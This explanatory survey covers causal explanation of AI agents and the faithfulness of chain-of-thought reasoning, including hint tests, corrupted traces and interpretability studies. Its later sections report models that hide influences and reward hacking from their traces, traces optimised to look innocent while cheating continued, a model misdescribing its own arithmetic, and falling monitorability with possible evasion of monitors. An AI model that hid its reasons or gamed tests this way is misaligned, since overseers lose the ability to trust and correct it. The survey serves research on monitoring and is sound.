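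Madumal and colleagues tested the models computationally in six environments and ran a study in which 120 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. People who received the causal explanations predicted the agents' behaviour better than those who received two other kinds of explanation. This is evidence that the explanations are useful, but the causal graph describes how the environment works, and an agent that learned by trial and error may have nothing corresponding to it.

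Nashed and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of explanation in one framework. They built a structural causal model from a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The framework can be used to find causes in any of these parts. It might explain a payment by the confirmed delivery, by the penalty for paying late, or by the low chance that waiting would bring new information. Exact computation can be slow, so they also developed approximations. They report that experiments with people confirmed the benefits of the approach.

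Both methods need a causal model of the task, but CEMA (Gyevnár et al., 2024) needs only a probabilistic model that can simulate what happens next. It generates many alternative versions of a situation and identifies the factors that best account for the agent's decision. In simulated driving tests, it identified the causes of decisions even with many other vehicles present. In a user study, people rated its explanations as highly as good explanations written by people.

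In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) let a language model choose which alternatives to simulate. In their system, AXIS, the model can send a simulator four kinds of query, which add a vehicle, remove one, make a vehicle act differently from a certain time, or retrieve what a vehicle was doing. The model drafts an explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds, and then writes a final one.

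In one scenario, the user asks why vehicle 0 changed to the left lane. The model may rerun the simulation without vehicle 1, which was merging into vehicle 0's path. In that run, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, and the model can use this result to support its explanation that vehicle 0 moved to avoid vehicle 1.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios of up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, with no human participants. It compared each explanation with an expert's and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from four options.

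AXIS raised the correctness scores of all five models by between 0.23 and 0.64 points compared with the same models without a simulator. Goal prediction accuracy improved with four models and stayed the same with the fifth. Action prediction accuracy improved with two and fell with three. Each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 0.10, so most of these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

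The comparison also favours AXIS because, for each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the explanation from the round with the best combined score for correctness and user preference, while the baseline had only one attempt. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several drafts. They report that drafts from individual rounds could also beat the baseline, but a fairer test would score only the final explanation and ask people to judge it.

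Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, divides a group's result among its members. The method combines interventions on agents' actions with Shapley values, a way of sharing credit from game theory. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = the average, over all orders of adding the agents, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S contains the agents that come before i and v(S) is the result with only those agents taking part. Suppose one agent checks suppliers, another checks the budget, and either can block a payment. Both block the 400-euro invoice. Let v be 1 if the payment is blocked and 0 otherwise. Whichever agent comes first changes v from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of ½.

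This gives a number where the modified definition gives only a joint cause. But the payment would still have been blocked completely if one agent had been removed, so a share of ½ doesn't measure the effect of removing that agent.

MACIE estimates the shares by sampling, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added agent. Weinberg tested it in four simulated settings where agents cooperated, competed or did both. It took an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor. An index of how much the group achieved beyond its members' individual contributions reached 0.461 in cooperative tasks. As evidence of accuracy, Weinberg cites a mean absolute share of 5.07 with a standard deviation below 0.05. Those figures suggest that the estimates are stable, but a method could return the same wrong shares every time. Simulations with known contributions would be a better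 test of accuracy, and finding the agent at fault in a real log would be a harder one.

### Guaranteeing that someone can know the cause

An explanation helps only the people who receive it. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, therefore ask whether a system always gives an agent enough information to know why something happened. They write this as a requirement that a program can check before anyone uses the system. In simplified notation, it is

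□ ( ψ → ∃X. K_a ( X is the cause of ψ among a's own actions ) )

Here □ means "at every moment", ψ is the result to explain, and K_a means "agent a knows that". An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every run that looks the same to the agent so far. So the agent must be able to work out what it could have done differently, whatever happened in the parts of the run it can't observe. The definition of a cause adapts actual causation to sequences of actions.

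The main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone bids. In a blind auction, bidders see only their own bids and results, and when the auction opens and closes. Suppose bidder 1 bids at the third step and loses to a bid at the second. Bidder 1 can't tell whether the winning bid came at the first step or the second, so the blind auction fails the requirement because bidder 1 doesn't know how early it needed to bid.

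Publishing every bid would meet the requirement, but it would also reveal what the other bidders did. Finkbeiner and colleagues add a privacy requirement that bidder 1 must never know whether bidder 2 is bidding at a given moment. The blind auction meets this requirement, but the public one doesn't. A third design meets both requirements by broadcasting a signal when the first bid arrives, without naming the bidder, so the losers learn how early they had to bid but not who won.

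This works only with at least three bidders. If there are two and bidder 1 hasn't bid, the signal must come from bidder 2. The program found this failure automatically. It also found that only the public auction, not the third design, lets bidder 1 know how its loss depended on the *other* bidders' actions.

The same conflict can arise with the purchasing agent. Suppose several suppliers compete for the remaining budget and the agent refuses one because an earlier payment left too little money. If the company publishes the remaining budget after each payment, the refused supplier can work out the largest invoice the budget could have covered. But if there are only two suppliers, each can also work out what the other charged.

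Finkbeiner and colleagues checked auctions with two to five bidders, and no check took longer than 10.4 seconds. They also checked a coin-matching game with up to 12 players and 4,096 transitions. For the kinds of requirement they tested, the computation needed grows polynomially with the size of the system and exponentially with the size of the formula for ψ. But each added player doubles the number of transitions, and nesting more statements about knowledge makes the general problem far harder.

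The check needs a finite model of all the system's possible behaviour. Writing one seems feasible for the fixed rules of an auction or a runtime, but nobody can write one for everything a language model might do. The logic also assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its observations, whereas a human supplier might have all the necessary information and never work out the answer.

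### How far the choice of model decides the answer

The definition of an actual cause is precise, but it applies to a model that people have to choose. In the first model of the 400-euro refusal, the two faults were jointly the cause. In the model where the agent checks the supplier list first, the missing approval was a cause and the exceeded budget was not. If the agent checks the budget first, the reverse is true. All three models give the same decision for every invoice, so past decisions can't be used to determine which model is right.

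The model's level of detail also affects which factors pass the but-for test. Suppose an *approved* supplier sends the 400-euro invoice. If the model includes the separate amounts, both the size of the invoice and the company's earlier commitments pass. An invoice for 250 euros would have fitted, and so would this one if the company had committed only 1,500. The company might prefer a model that includes only the invoice size, and the supplier might prefer one that includes only the earlier commitments.

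A model may also leave out the factor that the agent responds to. Suppose an agent pays every invoice that contains the words "pay today" and ignores the company's rules. If every past invoice with those words also met the rules, and every other invoice broke one, then a model that includes the rules but not the wording fits the records perfectly. Someone relying on that model would wrongly conclude that the agent paid each invoice because it met the rules.

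Defenders of causal models can reply that every explanation depends on a choice of terms, and that in a causal model this choice is at least explicit. A supplier who thinks the company has left something out can point to the missing variable. Some conclusions also hold across different models. In all three models of the 400-euro refusal, correcting only one fault leaves the refusal in place and correcting both leads to payment, which is what the supplier most needs to know. The models differ only in what would happen if an intermediate check were held fixed, and that matters more for assigning blame than for deciding what to do next.

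Experiments can settle some of the remaining disagreements, for example by varying the delivery record and the words "pay today" separately in a test environment. AXIS similarly runs the vehicles' actual decision-making program under changed conditions, so it doesn't require a separate model of that program. The result still depends on how well the simulator represents the environment. An agent based on a language model may also act differently on identical inputs, so a single changed run proves little and the company would have to compare many runs.

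Even a causal model that predicts every payment correctly describes only how the action depends on the inputs. Two neural networks could give the same answers even if one adds up the total and compares it with 2,000 euros while the other relies on some unrelated pattern. Changing the inputs can show that delivery affected the payment, which is a causal fact about the network. Finding out how the network reaches its decision requires other methods, such as intervening on the agent's written reasoning or comparing a causal model with the network's internal states.

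Engineers can also build a network so that its actions depend only on the stated factors. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, take an existing network and add a layer representing a few human concepts, followed by a new output stage that receives only those concepts. During training, they penalise the system if an absent concept affects the output, if the active concepts together fail to produce the right output, or if the effects of separate concepts don't add up.

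In one test, the network flew a simulated aircraft that had to stay behind another. The four concepts were climbing, diving and two ways of pursuing the lead aircraft, and two were active at any time. Rountree and colleagues swapped concept representations between situations and measured how much the output changed. The active concepts accounted for 94.5% of the effect. In an earlier design without the penalties, they accounted for 50.0%, as expected if all four concepts contributed equally. The earlier design still identified the concepts correctly more than 90% of the time, so it could correctly identify "climbing" while its control of the aircraft depended just as much on concepts that weren't active.

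Most of the improvement came from the network's structure, since the new design reached 88.1% without the penalties. The improvement also depends on good labels. When Rountree and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the data, the network identified concepts almost as accurately as before, but the active concepts' share of the effect fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in the version they used for that comparison. Removing one of the four concepts lowered the share to between 79.9% and 94.6%, depending on the concept.

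These results answer part of the objection because they concern how the network produces its output. But they describe the new output stage, which Rountree and colleagues trained to imitate the original network's performance, so they explain the agent's actions only if the modified network is in control. Each concept in the aircraft test is also a list of 16 numbers, so it can represent how the aircraft is climbing as well as whether it is. The list labelled "climbing" could carry other information that affects the controls, and the share measured for climbing would include all of that information's effect.

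## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the action

Rountree and colleagues built their network's output around labelled concepts, so they could measure how much each concept controlled the simulated aircraft. A language-model agent usually has no layer of labelled concepts. Its reasons are sentences in a trace, and it may have selected the action before writing them. To test whether the stated reasons produced the action, researchers change the prompt, the trace or the network's internal states and observe whether the action changes.

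### Four requirements for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues break their definition of faithfulness into four requirements. For the purchasing agent they would work as follows:

- Causal relevance: each stated step affects the conclusion. If someone changes "the warehouse has confirmed delivery" to "the warehouse has not confirmed delivery" and the agent still pays, that step fails.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning. An agent that pays because of the words "pay today" and then writes about the budget fails.
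- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause. If the agent pays only when the goods have arrived *and* the invoice contains "pay today", a trace that mentions only the goods fails.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standard, such as valid logic or the company's rules.

Completeness requires a description only of the factors that mattered most, not of every internal computation. Soundness fits less well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues write that it is not a strict requirement, since a model may really reason badly, but they also call the four jointly necessary. An agent that pays because of an arithmetic mistake, and reports that arithmetic, has explained itself as faithfully as the one that relied on a forged delivery note. It seems better to leave soundness to a solver and test the other three separately.

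Some researchers use "faithfulness" for something closer to soundness. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) generates a second version of a trace with an injected error and has a language model choose between the two. The trace scores well if the model usually chooses the original. This may catch careless reasoning, but like Yuan and colleagues' audit, it doesn't test whether the reasoning produced the answer.

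### Two routes from prompt to action

Information in the prompt can affect the action through the trace, or it can bypass the trace:

```
prompt → trace → action
prompt ────────→ action
```

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two routes with causal mediation analysis, a method that Judea Pearl set out in 2001. They apply it to multiple-choice answers, but it works the same way for payments. Let x be an invoice, x_h the same invoice with "pay today" added, and c and c_h the traces that the agent writes for each. If p(x, c) is the probability that the agent pays given invoice x and trace c, then

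```
direct effect   = average of [ p(x_h, c) − p(x, c) ]
mediated effect = average of [ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ]
```

For the direct effect, one changes the invoice and keeps the old trace. For the mediated effect, one keeps the old invoice and inserts the trace that the agent wrote for the other one. Here are some invented probabilities of payment for invoices whose delivery is in doubt:

| | Trace written without "pay today" | Trace written with "pay today" |
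|---|---|---|
| Invoice without "pay today" | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Invoice with "pay today" | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The direct effect is 0.40 and the mediated effect is 0.20, which add up to 0.60. But adding the words raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, a total effect of 0.80. The remaining 0.20 arises only when the invoice and the trace both change, so no single percentage describes how much of the influence passes through the trace.

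A trace can also mediate an influence without disclosing it. Suppose the agent writes "the delivery note looks good enough" only when an invoice demands payment today. That sentence helps cause the payment, but a manager who reads it doesn't learn that the invoice's demand prompted it.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers record a model's answer to a question, add a hint to the prompt that points to a different answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint made a difference in those cases, so they check whether the trace mentions it.

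Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, that accuracy fell by up to 36%, and that the traces never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models more explicit hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

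Later results vary more. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only an agent's final answer may therefore miss an influence acknowledged in its reasoning trace.

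Such rates depend partly on how researchers classify the traces, so small differences between them mean little. Young reports that three classification methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that appeal to a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

A low acknowledgment rate shows that traces leave out something that changed the answer. A high rate doesn't establish that the stated reasons produced the answer, since the other steps in the trace may still have no effect. The test also covers only the influences that someone thought to plant. A company that tests its agent by planting the phrase "pay today" won't discover that the agent favours invoices with a familiar logo.

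Zaman and Srivastava argue that these tests overstate unfaithfulness. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the trace didn't mention the hint. They then replaced those traces with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so some of the traces had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

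They also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

faithful@k = average of [ 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, m is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares beside the answer, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

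For an agent, however, the trace that matters is the one for the action it took. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a manager who read the trace for a single payment would usually find no mention of it.

Their mediation results are stronger evidence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, some of its effect passed through traces that never mentioned it, in every combination of small model and dataset. The direct effect was generally larger than the mediated effect for metadata hints, and smaller for black squares. So it would be wrong to dismiss all these traces as decoration added after the answer. The language model that checked traces for mentions of the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test on traces that contained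 none of the hint's words. Their conclusions held.

Part of this dispute is about what "faithfulness" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be complete, so a trace that carries the influence of "pay today" without mentioning it is unfaithful by their definition but may be faithful by Zaman and Srivastava's. Both sides recommend checking traces with other methods, and Barez and colleagues mainly object that researchers often skip this step. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the trace being faithful.

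### Corrupting the trace

Another approach alters the trace instead of the prompt. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) investigates what this variation depends on. Jia and Mu took questions that the model Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in several steps. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, across 21,238 continuations.

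| Questions | Correct answers without corruption | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On easy questions the model appears to reach its answer without using the steps, but it relies on them more on hard ones. Jia and Mu had corrupted steps by changing numbers only on the school mathematics, so they ran further tests to separate the effect of difficulty from that of corruption type. Changed numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on the harder arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. In their analysis, difficulty accounts for nearly all of the explained variation. But corruptions in words misled the model in only about a fifth of cases on those same problems, so the type of corruption can also matter a great deal.

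Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed errors less often.

Following a planted error doesn't prove that a model relies on its own steps. A model that is weak at a task may follow a wrong step because it can't recognise the mistake. Recovering from the error is just as ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the step or silently corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model decide which had happened, and it classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of the recoveries as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions.

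A network may also have more than one way to reach an answer, so a deleted step may have contributed even if the answer survives without it. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace for √144. The model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorized the fact. Similarly, correcting either of the two faults in the 400-euro invoice alone left the refusal in place. If the answer does change, the cause may be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, rather than the loss of that step.

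### When the task needs the reasoning

A trace should be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier failures came from questions that models could answer without a trace. They also argued that a model can't easily hide what it is doing when it needs to write out its reasoning. Other researchers had found that monitors reading coding agents' traces could reliably detect cheating. Jia and Mu's results fit this view, since errors in the trace mattered more on harder tasks.

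Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this isn't enough. They gave models a difficult medical diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient, and compared how often the models reached the correct answer. From the two rates they calculated

R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If models can reach the answer independently of the fact no more often than p₀, then R is the smallest share of the answers that the fact must have influenced. For example, suppose the purchasing agent pays 50% of doubtful invoices with the words "pay today" and 30% without them. Then R = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the words influenced at least 40% of the payments on invoices that contained them. If only 5% of those traces acknowledge the words, most of the influence goes unreported.

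To make sure the trace was necessary, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without one. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. Almost no traces contained an acknowledgment of either influence. The method gives these percentages for groups of answers but can't identify which individual answers either attribute influenced.

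Bürger and colleagues' explanation is that a model may need the trace for one part of a task but not for another. It might have to convert laboratory values step by step, then take the patient's sex into account in a single internal computation. Similarly, a purchasing agent might need to write out the sum of thirty ledger entries, but could take the words "pay today" into account in a single internal computation when it makes its final decision. They expect traces to become informative when the model needs many consecutive steps to work out how a factor affects its answer, as it probably did in Emmons and colleagues' tasks.

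This suggests that an agent is more likely to reveal a plan for an elaborate fraud in writing than a slight preference for a supplier. It also suggests that the trace for an ordinary invoice deserves little trust, because a current model can easily check three conditions and add three numbers.

### Measuring the flow of information

Planted hints have to suit a particular task. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for measures that apply to any task. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they require that

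```
H(A | C) is low          the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer
I(P; A | C) is near 0    given the trace, the prompt adds little about the answer
A depends causally on C  changing the trace changes the answer
```

They call these sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Their completeness condition is weaker than the one Barez and colleagues use. Suppose the purchasing agent's whole trace is "I will pay this invoice". The trace determines the action, the invoice adds nothing to it, and changing the sentence to "I will not pay" may well stop the payment. The trace would then meet all three conditions, even though it gives no reason for paying.

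To estimate how necessary the trace is to the answer, Jia and colleagues block the model's access to it and measure how far the answer probabilities shift. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the internal representation of each word, and how much of that sensitivity comes from words in the trace. They tested the measures on cases in which two models had changed their answers after a hint. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen scored as more faithful than DeepSeek on the sensitivity measures, as expected, but as less faithful on the measure based on blocking the trace.

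This is a weak test, because with only two models a useless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The measure was also judged against whether the models acknowledged hints, and Jia and colleagues looked for other measures because that standard has limits.

### From reasoning to decision to action

All these experiments concern answers to questions. An agent can also state one decision and carry out another. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied both links, from reasoning to stated decision and from stated decision to action, by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker. Poker is suitable because a program can estimate a player's chance of winning and compare it with the chance needed to justify a call. If a player must add 10 chips to call and the pot already holds 15, those 10 chips are 10/25 of the resulting pot, so calling gains chips on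 average if the player has more than a 40% chance of winning.

Wang first compared what the agents decided in writing with what they did. A program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and treated the last match as the agent's decision. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself in 26.4% of the decisions the program could read, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. The rates were 0.7% and 1.8% when the decision was taken from a separate line on which the agent had to state it. The phrase search had often picked an option that the agent mentioned while reasoning but rejected. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained for reasoning, contradicted its stated decision in 1.4% of cases, though only 62% of its responses included the line.

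Most of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore came from the parser. An auditor could make the same mistake by searching a purchasing agent's traces for "should pay." But the low rates are weak evidence about the agent's reasons, since an agent that pays because it read "pay today" can still write "DECISION: pay" and then pay.

To test the link between reasoning and decision, Wang had the agents write four labelled lines: their chance of winning, the price of staying in, the rule, and the decision. In one case Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. It correctly restated the rule, to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05, but then called, explaining that its hand was only marginally strong.

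Haiku's decision differed from a reference strategy's in 731 of 1,928 cases, and Wang could analyse 653 of these. The agent had misjudged its chances in 37.8% of them, and 28.8% were close calls. In the other 33.4%, it had stated reasonable numbers and the correct rule but hadn't followed the rule. In all but one of these 218 violations, the agent was more cautious than the rule prescribed. Arithmetic errors would probably have gone in both directions, so some general caution seems to have overridden the rule. When Wang instructed the agent to apply the rule mechanically, violations fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner violated the rule in only 8.4% of its analysable errors.

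In the example, the sentence about a marginal hand may well describe what produced the decision, while the lines with the numbers and the rule don't. Similarly, a purchasing agent could write that the total is 1,990 euros and the limit is 2,000, then hold the invoice because the total is uncomfortably close to the limit. Someone who kept only the formal part of its trace would lose the actual reason.

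These results depend partly on the reference strategy, because Wang looked for violations among decisions that differed from it. Wang argues that they don't depend on it, since they compare the agent's statements with each other. More importantly, none of these comparisons involves changing the reasoning to observe its effect on the decision. They can therefore show that an inconsistent trace isn't the whole explanation of a decision, but not that a consistent trace had any influence on it.

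### Explaining where a car will drive

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study driving models that receive camera images, write a short trace and output a path as a series of points. In their version, the trace has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "keep lane" or "turn right". They call a trace functional if writing it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the path, so a trace could be one without the other.

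In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the car may cross the line, then changes lanes. If these reasons produced the manoeuvre, the car should continue straight once someone removes the tree from the image.

They also give a stricter definition in terms of interventions. With o for the images, z₁ to z_K for the parts of the trace and a for the path, replacing part k with z′ must give

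p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z₁, …, z_{k−1}) = average of p(a | z_K)

where the average is over the later parts that the model generates from z′. The images can then affect the path only through the trace. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even though the images originally led the model to keep its lane.

Few real drivers could meet this standard. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is, so a usable path must also depend on the images. It would be more practical to require that the trace determine the manoeuvre and the images supply only the details.

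Because interventions are hard to use during training, Foutter and colleagues check consistency instead. They check that the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They point out that a model can pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the trace.

Foutter and colleagues also compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. The second version had received further training that rewarded accurate paths. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers measured how far each path was from an expert's. The second version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where its explanations were better, but it also improved in scenes where neither explanation fitted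 and in some where the first version's explanation was better.

So driving can improve without any improvement in the stated reasons. The trace may still have affected the path, because a model could rely on a flawed explanation and still drive well. Foutter and colleagues edit the images in a later test, but that doesn't establish whether the explanation affects the path either. If removing the tree changes both the explanation and the path, the explanation may have changed the path, or the images may have changed each of them separately. Distinguishing these possibilities requires keeping the images the same and replacing the explanation, as in the mediated effect.

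### Evidence from inside the model

People also misreport their reasons. Barez and colleagues argue that it is still fair to expect better from a language model, because researchers can inspect its internal states in a way that they can't inspect a person's thoughts.

Their standard for this is causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to internal states of the network and changing those states has the effects that the simple model predicts. For the purchasing agent, the simple model might add up the total and compare it with 2,000 euros. To test it, one can run the network on a 400-euro invoice, copy the internal state that supposedly represents the total (2,140 euros with the full fee), and insert that state while the network processes the 250-euro invoice. The simple model predicts that the agent will now refuse to pay. If the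 agent still pays, either that state doesn't represent the total or the total doesn't determine the payment.

Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network combined features that calculate with others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the model was asked how it had obtained the answer, its explanation was that it had added the digits and carried the one. Both methods give 95, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the difference.

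Barez and colleagues treat this account as incomplete. It seems worse than that, since the model described a procedure it apparently hadn't used. But the model gave this description in reply to a later question, so the case is weaker evidence about traces that a model writes before answering. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, a model wrote such a trace for a trigonometry problem that came with the hint that the answer was 4. The written calculation ended in 4, but the model's internal states indicated that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

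Methods that change a network's internal states provide the most direct evidence about how it reached its answer, but they take a lot of work and scale poorly. Networks spread a computation over many components, so changing one state may disturb others unrelated to the stated reason.

A cheaper option is to train a detector that labels traces as faithful or unfaithful. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of detector on 14,996 traces from eight models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 when the subject, the model or the language changed, and one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in a different language. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs. The paper's own detector was more stable but gave no verdict on 51% of the traces, and combining four runs of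 an ordinary detector worked almost as well. A company therefore couldn't assume that a detector validated on English mathematics problems would work on German invoices.

### When the trace is a proof

A formal derivation can also come after the choice, as it did for some of the models that solved a problem before formalising it. Corrupting the derivation may not reveal this if a checker controls the action. The Airlock would reject the purchasing agent's corrupted proof and stop the payment even if the agent had chosen to pay before writing the proof. The stopped payment would show only that the Airlock works, not why the agent chose to pay.

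Testers therefore have to vary the words "pay today" and the delivery record separately, and check what the agent *requests* each time. If the agent still requests payment when delivery is unconfirmed, and the request fails only because the agent can't prove the obligation to pay, then it wasn't relying on delivery when it chose to pay.

A designer can also have a separate program compute the action from formal facts that a model has written down, much as in Lyu and colleagues' method. If that program never receives the invoice, the invoice can affect the action only through the trace, so its direct effect is zero. But "pay today" can still influence which facts the model writes down.

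## How training changes the reasons an agent gives

The training that teaches an agent how to act also teaches it what to write in its trace. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score can depend on the action, the trace or both.

### How a reward reaches the trace

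Let x be the prompt, c the trace and a the action. In a simple version of the method, each attempt shifts the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − R̄) · ∇[ log p(c | x) + log p(a | x, c) ]

where R is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the average reward for attempts at that task, and ∇ gives the direction in which the expression in brackets rises fastest. An above-average reward makes both the trace and the action more likely, even when R depends only on the action. Such a reward shapes the trace indirectly, by reinforcing whatever text came before a good action. A reward that also scores the trace shapes it directly.

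Suppose the company rewards its purchasing agent for every payment that turns out to be correct, and most training invoices that contain "pay today" are in order. The agent can then do well by paying whenever it reads those words. If it also writes a paragraph about the delivery, each successful payment reinforces that paragraph too. The company might add a reward for traces that cite the delivery record, but the agent could earn it by citing the record while still basing its decision on the words "pay today".

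Jia and colleagues observed the indirect effect in a small model, Gemma-3-1B, trained on arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a professor's guess that was right three times in four, and the reward depended only on the model's answer. As training went on, the model followed wrong guesses much more often, but its traces seldom contained the guessed number. In a second task, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing the tests they could see. They often returned a table of the expected outputs instead of a repair, and almost never disclosed this in their traces.

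In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model during training when a monitor found signs in its trace that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong optimisation pressure, the traces came to look innocent, but the model still cheated at a significant rate. The researchers therefore advised developers not to apply such pressure to the chain of thought, even if that means less improvement in behaviour.

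### What OpenAI reports about its own models

OpenAI tries to follow this advice by not penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, which reproduces a company announcement. Some of its automated graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, nevertheless assessed the chain of thought during the training of released models. OpenAI corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the grading had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

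Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. It requires less than faithfulness, since a trace can reveal misconduct without fully explaining the action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much. But on some tasks that models could do with little reasoning, the traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

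The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, are worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes the card's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The commentary predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer do what OpenAI relies on it to do.

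OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitoring under adversarial conditions, a finding largely based on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to do so. The company found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but this is less reassuring for routine payments, which are such tasks.

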